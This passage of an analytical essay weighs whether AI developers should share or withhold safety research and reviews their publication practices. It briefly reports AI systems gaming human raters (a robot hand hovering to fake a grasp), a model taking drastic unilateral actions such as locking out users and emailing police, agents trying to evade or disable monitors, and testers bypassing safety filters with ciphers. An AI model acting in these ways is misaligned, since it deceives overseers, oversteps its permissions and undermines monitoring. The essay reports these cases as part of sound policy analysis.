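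The closest thing to a safety method in Pinter's model is verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to fake success. Pinter finds that firms do not always buy too little of it. If all of them verify more, useful production expands, wages rise, and each firm gains less than it expected. A small coordinated cut in verification would improve welfare if there were no shared disaster, but could raise or lower it once the disaster is included. However, welfare would rise if firms together moved a little money from AI capacity to verification, and no firm has a reason to do that alone.

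This is evidence against letting competition set the level of safety spending, but it has little bearing on whether companies should pool their research, because each firm in the model pays for its own verification and learns nothing from the others. The model also doesn't test the claim that rivalry between developers makes their products safer, because customers cannot switch to a safer AI provider. Pinter leaves that possibility for future work. Prices do provide some restraint in the model, but even that depends on agents that care about profit.

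Pinter also asked four language models, three times each, for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates implied that agents would divert 1% to 7% of capacity, that the yearly chance of a shared disaster would be 0.1% to 1.3%, and that the feedback between the two would add very little. The paper presents this as exploratory. The values are language models' guesses, not measurements, and some of the more pessimistic scenarios implied a disaster probability above 60%.

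### What a careful developer could do with a lead

A developer could use a lead in safety to set a standard. If it can show that a deception probe works at a reasonable cost, lawmakers and large customers can demand one, and its rivals then have to catch up. On this view, the developer needs to keep the method to itself for a while, because being ahead gives it influence and rewards it for investing early.

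A lead can also give a careful developer time for extra tests. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend four of those months on testing and stay ahead. But if it publishes a method that saves the rival three months, its lead shrinks to three months, and it must shorten the tests or fall behind.

The argument about time applies only to methods that speed up the rival. Some do, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell. A probe that only detects deception might save the rival no time, and could slow it down if the rival has to fix what the probe finds. The argument also assumes that the leader will use its lead to proceed carefully. Rivals cannot easily check this, and investors may not allow it.

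*On closed-door AI safety research* argues that sharing safety methods with every developer is better than risking that a less careful one wins the AI race without them. The post also considers a possible benefit of secrecy, which is that less careful developers would have to build their own safety teams, leaving fewer people to make models more capable. But that would happen only if the law or their customers required safety from them.

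### Safety hoarding

A company that keeps a safety method to itself in order to develop it can at least claim that the method gets used. *On closed-door AI safety research* is about commercial reasons for withholding that may have nothing to do with development. Its author is confident that frontier developers keep some safety research internal but "much less confident" about why. The post, written during a training programme for safety researchers, draws on public reports and conversations with current and former employees, and its author calls it "speculative in places".

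Competition can give companies several reasons to keep safety research private. A company may want corporate customers to see it as the only safe choice, or may not want to give rivals a method that makes models more useful, such as a reliable way to stop models from gaming their tasks. It may also expect stricter laws and hope to be the first to comply. If it thinks the public will soon care more about AI risk, it may delay publishing a result until doing so would help its image more.

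Other incentives discourage companies from using the research. A company might keep quiet about a safety method that is too expensive to run, because critics would ask why it had not adopted the method. It might also prefer not to draw attention to a problem it cannot solve. The case for proprietary development does not justify this secrecy, since the company earns nothing by developing the finding and gains only because nobody else knows about it.

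The author thinks innocent explanations probably account for most unpublished safety research. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team could spend on the next model. Companies may apply a result to their own systems first and publish it much later. Many improvements are small pieces of engineering that researchers do not consider worth a paper, although together they may matter a good deal.

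These reasons for withholding predict different behaviour. The table lists some of those in the post, with answers inferred from each.

| Reason for not publishing | Does the company use the finding? | Would help with writing up get it published? |
|---|---|---|
| To remain the safest choice for customers | Yes | No |
| To be first to comply with a future law | Probably, or it holds it ready | No |
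| The method costs too much to run | No | No |
| The problem has no solution yet | Perhaps, to guide research | No |
| The team has no time to write | Yes | Probably |
| The improvement seems too minor for a paper | Yes | Probably, in a short informal note |

If developers withhold most research for innocent reasons, such as the effort of writing it up, making publication easier would lead them to release a lot of it. If they no longer had to make that effort and still kept their most useful results private, hoarding would become a more likely explanation, though they could also be withholding results out of concern about misuse.

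Hoarding research also has disadvantages for the company. Publishing attracts researchers and builds a reputation for safety, and an unpublished result may lose its value if a rival finds it independently or a new generation of models makes it obsolete. The list of incentives shows that a company could gain by hoarding, but not how often the gain is large enough to decide whether it publishes.

### Crash data at autonomous-vehicle companies

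The post's main evidence from another industry is a study of self-driving cars. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) investigated why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations by video for 50 to 90 minutes each, recruiting them through their own professional networks. Six worked for traditional vehicle manufacturers or suppliers, and six, including a university professor, worked on specialised self-driving technology. The interviewees included engineers, research scientists and managers, nearly all with at least five years' experience. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the findings into themes.

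All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing. One complained that many self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area were collecting the same data over and over. They did not regard privacy or technical difficulty as the main obstacle. Most already blurred people's faces, and their companies had tools for reducing and processing large amounts of data. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that such problems are sometimes an excuse for not sharing.

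The interviewees worried more about what a rival could learn from their data. A company's choice of which events to record reveals how it defines a dangerous situation. The format and labels hint at how it builds its machine-learning systems, and the crashes show where those systems fail. The data can also raise questions about who was legally at fault in a crash. One interviewee's company could not release some of its data because they came from prototypes that never reached production.

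Crash data are also expensive to make useful. Vehicles record an enormous amount of ordinary driving, and staff have to search it for the rare dangerous moments, label them and work out what went wrong. Many interviewees said that identifying a safety problem could take more time and money than solving it. They thought this work made the data their company's intellectual property, though they accepted that road safety is a public good.

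This partly supports the argument about incentives, since companies might collect and label less data if they had to give it away. It also supports the argument about access, since none of the interviewees reported using outside safety-critical data to design vehicles, and academic researchers make do with simulations, police reports and dashcam footage. But secrecy also means that each company learns mainly from its own crashes, so a driver may die in a situation that another company's engineers already understand. Sandhaus and colleagues contrast this with Volvo, which let other manufacturers use its seat-belt design freely, and that design became standard equipment.

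Twelve interviews can show how people in an industry think, but not how much data companies withhold or whether withholding it benefits them. People recruited through the researchers' contacts may also be unusually sympathetic to sharing. The closest parallel in AI to this data is a developer's record of its own models' failures, which would likewise reveal how the developer tests and trains them. A general method, such as a probe design, reveals less about the company that produced it, so the study is weaker evidence about methods than about data.

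The LessWrong post also notes that self-driving car companies generally have to demonstrate safety before they can deploy their vehicles, whereas developers of language models do not. Safety knowledge therefore helps a car company reach the market sooner, and sharing it could help rivals do the same. Stricter AI laws could give frontier developers the same reason to keep their safety research to themselves, unless the laws also required them to share it.

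## The case for withholding some findings because publication can do harm

Publishing a finding about AI safety can do harm, which may be a reason to withhold it even when nobody would profit from the secrecy. A published weakness in a safeguard may reach people who want to exploit it. A better training method may help all developers, including careless ones, build more capable models sooner. A safety method that only partly works may convince people that their unsafe models are safe. Those who worry about these harms usually still favour publishing most safety research. They disagree with supporters of pooling about which findings to withhold and whether anyone can identify them in time.

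### Openness about safety and openness about capabilities

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected nearly every kind of openness to do good in the short term, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. His long-term concern was with AI systems at least as capable as people. Openness about algorithms and code could make it harder to ensure that such systems do what their developers intend, because it could help rivals catch up with the leading developer. The leader would then have less time for safety work and would find it harder to accept a safety measure that slows its system down.

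Bostrom uses a deliberately simple model to explain why secrecy favours large groups. Suppose an advanced AI system requires k key ideas. A lone researcher has probability p of finding any one of them in a given period, and a larger group has the higher probability q. If each has to find all k ideas unaided, the group is more likely to succeed by a factor of

**(q/p)^k**

If a researcher would find a given idea about once in ten years, their chance of finding it in a single year is 9.5%, and the chance for a group of ten such researchers is 63%. With five ideas missing, the group is about 13,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all within the year. Once other people have published four of the five, the group is only about 7 times as likely to find the remaining one.

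Bostrom treated safety techniques differently, writing that openness about them "seems unambiguously good, at least if it doesn't spill over too much" into other kinds of openness. A technique for controlling AI is useful whichever developer finishes first, and sharing it need not bring anyone closer to finishing. But a safety technique may also be one of the ideas developers still need to build advanced AI, in which case publishing it makes AI safer but also makes the race closer.

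### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Misuse raises a separate problem, because publication can inform both the people who attack a system and the people who defend it. To compare the two effects, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether potential attackers would have found the result alone and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who could apply a result but not discover it. For defenders, they ask how many people would work on a fix, whether an effective fix exists and how easily it would spread.

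When OpenAI delayed releasing the weights of GPT-2, a language model, in 2019, critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually warn a software company about a flaw and then publish it. This works well for software because the company can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it automatically. Other flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Criminals have also used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no update can stop people from recognising one another by voice.

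A weakness in an AI safeguard could be easy to fix, like a software flaw that can be patched, or hard to fix, like a flaw in locks that are already installed. Suppose 10 people know how to get past a safeguard that many AI companies use, and 50 more would learn how if the method were published. If nobody publishes it, the companies take a year to find and fix the weakness. A rough measure of the danger over that year is the number of people who know about the weakness, multiplied by the months of exposure and the share of systems still exposed.

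| What happens | Danger if the weakness stays secret | Danger if someone publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication leads to a fix within a month, and every company installs it | 120 | 60 |
| Publication leads to a fix within a month, but it reaches only half the systems | 120 | 390 |
| No fix exists that year | 120 | 720 |

In this example, publication reduces the danger only if a fix reaches everyone within two months. Warning the companies a month before telling the public would cut the danger to 10 in the first row, but only to 340 in the second. Fixes are especially hard to spread to models with released weights.

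It is less clear whether to withhold an improved training method, such as a better way to make models follow instructions. Rival developers could find the method themselves, so publication mainly gives it to them sooner. A smaller group that could apply the method but not invent it gains more, and it may want a model that follows harmful instructions. Publication makes AI safer only if developers adopt the method, and they will adopt it fastest if it also makes their models more useful. The safety methods that spread most easily are therefore often the ones most likely to speed up capability research.

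Publishing a detector, such as the deception probe, can also help people evade it. The team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles that got past their detector were harder to detect afterwards unless they retrained it on many of those articles. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making detectors freely available.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, but they measured nothing and left out the ordinary benefits of open science. They also reject the argument that a researcher may as well publish because somebody else soon will, and suggest asking what decision the whole field should make. This is good advice for people writing a rule for the field, but how much a single developer can achieve through secrecy still depends on what its rivals are about to publish.

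### The dispute over RLHF

Researchers developed RLHF as a safety technique, and companies then used it to build commercial chatbots. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind paper on RLHF, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that researchers have to implement basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also build directly on RLHF.

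Christiano thought the harm from RLHF was small. Without it, companies could have trained their models to imitate good answers, which he considered nearly as effective. He expected RLHF to become more important as models improved, but thought other people would have developed it by then. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought holding RLHF back would have had a downside, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly once they realised their mistake.

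Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and ChatGPT, released in late 2022. He said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and added something like $10 billion to investment in AI. He asked why no other company focused on capabilities had developed RLHF if others were bound to do so anyway. He set aside Anthropic because many of its staff had come from the same group.

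Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Comparisons of two later versions of GPT-3, only one of which had gone through RLHF, had found real but modest differences. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which commenters believed Microsoft had built without RLHF. He thought it behaved too badly to be a viable product. Another commenter suspected that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

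Habryka's and Christiano's estimates of the effect were closer than their conclusions suggest. Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would increase it by 2–5%. Christiano guessed that this would bring AI with broadly human abilities forward by one or two weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building such systems. Both guesses are for the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka attributed at least half of it to RLHF. Neither had data that could settle the question, and Christiano was judging his own work.

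Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed the method anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that it matters when a method arrives, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right that the commenter's argument leaves out timing, but developing a method earlier also brings forward whatever harm it does.

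The argument bears more on whether to do such research than on whether to publish it. OpenAI helped develop RLHF and then built ChatGPT, so it could have released the same product without publishing the method. Secrecy might have slowed its rivals, but it would also have prevented outsiders from studying a technique that millions of people were about to rely on.

### Publishing interpretability research

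Interpretability researchers had a similar argument in 2023. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote that they knew of no case in which trying to make a network easier to understand had directly made it more capable. But two papers on more efficient model designs had drawn on Anthropic's published work on induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in a text.

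Standard language models compare each word with all the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this part of the work. The two papers proposed designs whose computation grows more slowly. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines them and argues that they would probably not bring advanced AI much closer. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a more favourable account of what such research can do for capabilities. It says that sustained study of attention, the mechanism that makes these comparisons, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements", although much of that study was informal.

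A small effect so far offers only limited reassurance. Hobbhahn and Chan expected the safety benefits and capability risks to grow together, because both depend on how well researchers understand the models. They collected opinions from several colleagues, including Lucius Bushnaq and Neel Nanda. Bushnaq thought that reliably detecting deception might require enough understanding to write a model as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that this knowledge could also greatly increase capabilities. Nanda thought that research that would do harm if published was mostly not worth doing, and that newcomers worried about this far too much. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work to a few trusted people first.

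Hobbhahn and Chan also gave a reason for secrecy unrelated to capabilities. Developers might train their models to pass published tests for deception without making them honest, so they wanted researchers to keep some tests in reserve. This argument applies more to the test questions than to the method. A group could publish how its deception probe works and withhold some of the lies it uses to check the probe.

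The debate did not stop researchers at frontier developers from publishing interpretability work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), for example, has co-authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### A nonprofit that kept its research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, adopted a much stricter policy in 2018. It would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI had no product to protect, so it had no commercial reason for secrecy.

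Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, explained the policy in *2018 Update*. One reason was that nobody could predict whether MIRI's theoretical insights would also advance capabilities. Soares thought MIRI could safely publish insights like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to control rounding errors but does not make computers faster. Insights like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, might be dangerous to spread. Since MIRI could not tell which kind it would find, he favoured long delays.

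He also believed secrecy helped researchers think. Those who expected to publish had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's early work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which were far less useful to most scientists than James Clerk Maxwell's later equations of electromagnetism.

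Allen and Potts would expect the opposite, since in their account people pool fragments that are worth little until combined. Soares's own example fits their account rather well. Most scientists could wait for Maxwell's equations, but as Soares describes it, Maxwell found the mathematics by reading Faraday's work, which he could not have done if Faraday had kept it private.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder to hire, raise money and get useful criticism. Ben Pace, commenting on Rob Bensinger's post *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), thought the policy was very bad for building the field but suited MIRI's stated aim of working directly on the problem.

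Two years later, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported "limited progress" on the research, and MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* that it was scaling the work back. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* also repeats Soares's verdict that these lines of research had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in them to keep them as their main focus.

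The project's failure is weak evidence against secrecy, because ambitious research often fails and nobody ran an open version for comparison. But Soares had said in 2018 that MIRI would not release the technical details anytime soon, so readers of the announcement learned that the work had failed without learning what MIRI had tried.

### Flawed methods and false confidence

Publication can also spread a method that works less well than people believe. RLHF depends on people's judgement, and people sometimes approve of the wrong thing. In early experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people rating it. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists this as an example of how the method can reward deception. A language model could similarly learn to give convincing but false answers.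 If every developer uses RLHF because it is freely available and makes models better behaved, fewer may look for something better.

Christiano did not find this objection persuasive. He thought that without RLHF, developers would have hidden the same faults with cruder fixes. Researchers who want to study the faults can still train models without RLHF.

Developers can also publish a method's flaws along with the method, as OpenAI did with the robot hand. A fuller account may take much longer to appear. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper and colleagues (2023) noted "relatively little public work systematizing" the flaws of RLHF, six years after the paper that introduced this form of it. They proposed standards for what companies should disclose about their use of RLHF. They add in a summary of the research, *Open Problems and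 Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, that disclosure would give companies better incentives and help researchers track progress on the remaining problems. A pool that required its members to report failures could shorten the delay.

Secrecy can make false confidence worse, because it removes outside checks. Bostrom thought developers could more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its capabilities, since they get more objective feedback on what it can do. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' optimism, so he expected outside involvement to help safety research more than capability research.

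In interpretability research, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Both papers passed peer review, and anyone can now test one explanation against the other.

### Why early findings are the hardest to sort

Withholding only the harmful findings requires someone to recognise them. Suppose researchers produce 100 findings, of which 10 would do harm if published. A reviewer who judges each finding correctly 90% of the time will hold back 9 of the harmful ones and 9 of the harmless ones. If the findings are so new that the reviewer is right only 60% of the time, the reviewer will hold back 6 harmful and 36 harmless findings, and publish the other 4 harmful ones.

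The field loses one useful finding for every harmful one withheld if it has the better reviewer, and six if it has the worse. Even the worse reviewer would be better than publishing everything if a harmful finding did more than six times as much damage as a useful one did good. That is possible because a few findings account for most of the impact of research, as Hobbhahn and Chan point out. They warn that, for the same reason, a series of harmless publications does not show that the next important one will be harmless.

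Allen and Potts recommend pooling when nobody yet knows what a new technology is good for. At that stage it is also hard to know what harm the technology might do, so a rule that depends on sorting findings by potential harm is least reliable when the case for pooling is strongest. Soares accepted that early findings are hard to sort, but he concluded that researchers should keep them private until they know more. His argument has some force because a group can publish later but cannot undo publication. He also acknowledged that waiting leaves others less time to build on a finding and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

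It is easy to tell how dangerous some findings are, even at an early stage. A working method for bypassing a safeguard that companies have not fixed is plainly dangerous, while the finding that a probe mistakes jokes for lies is probably not. Researchers can therefore set firm rules for these cases without setting one for new training methods, whose benefits and risks are both larger and harder to predict.

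Bostrom thought that openness does less harm early on, when advanced AI is still far away, because most of what a developer publishes would have spread anyway by the time the race becomes dangerous. Allen and Potts are concerned with a different early stage, when people know little about a particular technology. A new kind of deception probe can be at that stage even if advanced AI is close. Its developers would still have good reason to pool what they knew, but they could no longer assume that rivals would have learned it anyway before it mattered.

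## What frontier developers publish, share and withhold

Frontier developers decide for themselves which safety findings to release, and they seldom explain their decisions. Outsiders have to infer their practices from company policies, statements by current and former staff, and published papers, tools and reports. This evidence is fairly good for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but limited for Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers.

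### Policies and staff accounts

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, "while increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". Two years earlier, Bostrom had similarly distinguished openness about safety techniques from openness about capabilities. The charter does not mention competition as a reason to publish less. It also sets no rule about which findings OpenAI must release or how soon, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has kept to the charter.

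Eight years later, OpenAI's chief executive set out a new list of principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not mention publishing research. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a general shift from safety and long-term risk in the charter towards social and economic questions in the new principles. OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, so its policy on publishing research may not have changed.

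Accounts from people who have worked at OpenAI conflict on how much of its safety research the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer there, wrote in July 2025 that many people at the company worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. He added that most of this work went unpublished and that OpenAI should release more of it. An OpenAI researcher disputed part of this in an online discussion. He thought the company had published most of its research on catastrophic risks but did little of it, because it rewarded staff more for putting safeguards into products than for writing papers. Someone else with experience at OpenAI replied that they had faced pressure on several projects not to publish work that drew attention to catastrophic risk. The researcher then accepted that he had probably been lucky.

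Two more accounts come secondhand from unnamed former employees. A policy researcher said approval to publish became harder to get over several years, especially for papers that identified a problem without offering a solution. A former member of OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team recalled that the team was mostly free to publish. None of these people denies that a good deal of safety work stayed inside the company, but they disagree about whether managers blocked it or nobody had a reason to write it up.

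Accounts of Anthropic's policy are more favourable, though most come from its own staff. In late 2023 a prominent researcher there, speaking privately and anonymously, said that the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but did not publish everything. In 2025 a second researcher, also anonymous, said that teams were very free to publish and weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

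Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, gave a similar description when he moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that Anthropic kept its work on training models and designing products private but published its safety work because it treated safety as research. He argued that everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how to be, which is close to the case for pooling early research. He had spent more than twenty hours questioning people at Anthropic, from its founders to junior researchers, but had not yet worked there. He also acknowledged that he had received special treatment and did not know whether other recruits would get the same assurances.

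Carlini left Google DeepMind because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He wrote that he had kept publishing only by forcing his papers through regardless of the rules. He thought research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientific papers should not be hedged like legal briefs. He kept the details of his complaints private.

A month later the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the report, which relied on seven current and former scientists. They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's competitive position. Papers about generative AI that the company considered "strategic" faced a six-month embargo, and authors had to persuade several staff members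 before they could publish. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also told the newspaper that the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

The embargo would mainly affect capability research, which supporters of open safety research might be glad to see delayed. The other complaint concerns safety more directly, because a finding that one model is easier to misuse than another is a safety result. Fear of misuse could justify delaying a list of a rival's weaknesses, but not hiding that Google's own model performed worse on a test. The newspaper's sources were anonymous. Carlini's account supports them on the difficulty of approval, but he had just left and could have been one of them. The *Washington Post* had earlier reported a policy under which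 Google would release AI papers only after it had had the chance to use their findings in products.

Google DeepMind still publishes safety research. In the same month as the *Financial Times* report, it released a long account of its approach to making AGI safe. In September 2026 Google opened the DeepMind Institute, which began with four essays. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* describes one by the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who argue that developers can keep a model's reasoning readable. They suggest limiting how much sequential computation a model may do without leaving a readable trace. An idea like this is of very little use to a competitor, so publishing it does not show that the company has relaxed its rules for more valuable results.

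The company's direction makes it seem unlikely that the embargo has ended. In August 2026 Google reorganised its AI work, and employees told Fortune (2026) that the change pulled DeepMind closer to its parent. Insider.gr's *Google*, relaying the *Financial Times*, described the aim as turning a culture of scientific research into a business built on AI products. But a reorganisation is weak evidence about publication rules, and nobody has publicly confirmed whether the embargo is still in place.

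### Results, tools, failures and access

Developers disclose results most regularly in system cards, which they release with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's cards cover the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and the outside organisations that tested the model. Google's documents for its Gemini models report content safety and advanced capabilities separately. Anthropic's April 2026 policy adds public risk reports, and the company promises to minimise redactions and give outside reviewers private versions.

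Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced that month, were unusually full. It published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and another British institute published their own evaluations. But Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) object in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that Anthropic redacted key sections and relied substantially on internal methods. They chose this example because they know of no more cooperative disclosure by a developer.

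Companies also publish advice on safety testing. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a paper that Anthropic released in November 2026 about weaknesses in common safety tests. Many tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user over a whole conversation, and that the tested model fail if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. In its example, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative and gradually turns the conversation into a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic would also count needless refusals as faults, because a model that refuses every question about suicide may score well and still fail someone who needs help.

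Anthropic released Petri, software that lets outsiders use AI models to audit other models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) dates the announcement of its second version to January 2026. Unlike a deception probe, Petri works on any model that answers queries, because it tests what the model does in simulated situations.

Companies release less about failures. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude 4 that the model sometimes locked users out of their systems, or emailed journalists and the police, when it had access to a command line, instructions to show initiative and evidence of serious wrongdoing by those users. Some news coverage then treated Claude as uniquely dangerous, although Anthropic had found the behaviour by looking for it. Rivals would have seen that disclosing such findings can bring bad publicity.

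In October 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it detects misaligned behaviour in frontier models. According to Kumari, OpenAI tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced AI agents to evade the monitors or switch them off. Other developers can learn from such an account what to look for, but to check it they would need the original logs, the exact model version, the model's instructions and the tools it could use.

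Most failure data stays with the company that collects it. The examples in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) are logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust models and the scores from internal tests. Anthropic has a tool called Clio that analyses conversations while protecting privacy, but Strauss and colleagues note that it covers people who use Anthropic's app and leaves out business customers who build Claude into their own products. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people about self-driving cars, and the interviewees' companies also guarded records of failure more closely than privacy required.

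Access is the most unequal of the four. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examine versions of their safety filters that the public cannot use. The government testers found ways to bypass the filters, including writing requests in cipher, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. University researchers generally do not get comparable access to a company's best models.

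Outside researchers can work with models whose weights are open. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists releases by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and notes that Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, have also released the open Gemma and gpt-oss models. Meta released the weights of its Llama models. An outside team can therefore test a probe on a DeepSeek model but not on OpenAI's flagship. There is little to report about xAI except that, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, it was one of six major developers, including OpenAI and Google, that scored zero for information about their models in a 2025 transparency index.

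| Release | What an outsider can reproduce |
|---|---|
| Petri | The audit, on any model that answers queries |
| Anthropic's advice on safety tests | The recommended method, but not Anthropic's scores without its scenarios and scoring instructions |
| OpenAI's account of its monitors | The general design of the tests, but not the results without the incident records and the monitors |
| Reports on Claude Mythos Preview | Very little of the evidence that the model was safe enough |
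| The DeepMind Institute's essay on readable reasoning | The argument only |
| Gemma, gpt-oss, Llama and DeepSeek weights | Experiments on the internals of those models, given enough computing power |

### Counting published safety research

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy mapped companies' safety publications in 2024, covering only technical work on models before deployment. Strauss and colleagues built on their data and extended the period to March 2025. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, then used an AI model to pick out the ones about safety and reliability. Of these, 383 had a company author and 795 had a university author.

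Many of these papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also split credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. A company with two of four authors gets credit for half the paper. The next table uses this method and covers all generative AI research, including safety.

| Company | Citations per paper | Generative AI papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Citations |
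|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |

On this adjusted count, about 16% of the companies' papers (roughly 240) concerned safety, compared with 12% of the universities' (roughly 430). Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the six universities. But Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety work was cited most, followed by OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, all well ahead of the universities'.

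These figures are a better measure of influence than of openness. Google DeepMind leads the count partly because it is a large research organisation. If only 16% of its papers concerned safety, it would still have about 155, more than twice Anthropic's entire output. Strauss and colleagues may also have undercounted some companies' research. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, and their data lack a proper entry for OpenAI's best-known paper on RLHF, which has some 13,000 citations. They did count research posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, but not system cards.

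Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with risks in everyday use that Strauss and colleagues considered serious, such as misinformation, medical advice, persuasion and false statements. Just four papers in the collection examined moderation and filtering, which companies use constantly. Under the theory of a temporary commons, companies would share filters less because they are finished products with commercial value. Strauss and colleagues emphasise that companies also have an incentive to keep quiet about faults that might lead to lawsuits, which is consistent with the gap too.

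Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. The drop came before the *Financial Times* report on the new rules and is consistent with it. They suggest competition as a cause, but they cite that same report, so they are not an independent source for this explanation. They also point to DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the developer of the Gemini product.

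Two studies of AI research in general show a similar decline in industry's presence at conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, finds that the share with an industry author has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021, while the remaining industry papers document their experiments better than before. One possible reason for the better documentation is that the industry researchers who still submit have academic habits. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds a fall in industry-funded papers after 2020, but notes that companies may have moved to faster outlets such as preprints.

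*Whose Safety?* (2026), the largest recent collection, also covers conferences. It gathers 69,290 papers accepted at ten venues between 2020 and 2025 and measures how the share of safety research changed by year and venue. These counts can show whether the field is paying more attention to safety, but they don't include work that companies chose not to submit.

### Do the most important safety claims have the least evidence?

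A company can publish many papers and still leave its most important claims impossible to check. Vishwarupe and colleagues, four computer scientists at Oxford, argued in May 2026 that this is normal in AI safety. They wrote for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and proposed that the conference not treat claims that can't be checked as ordinary scientific findings.

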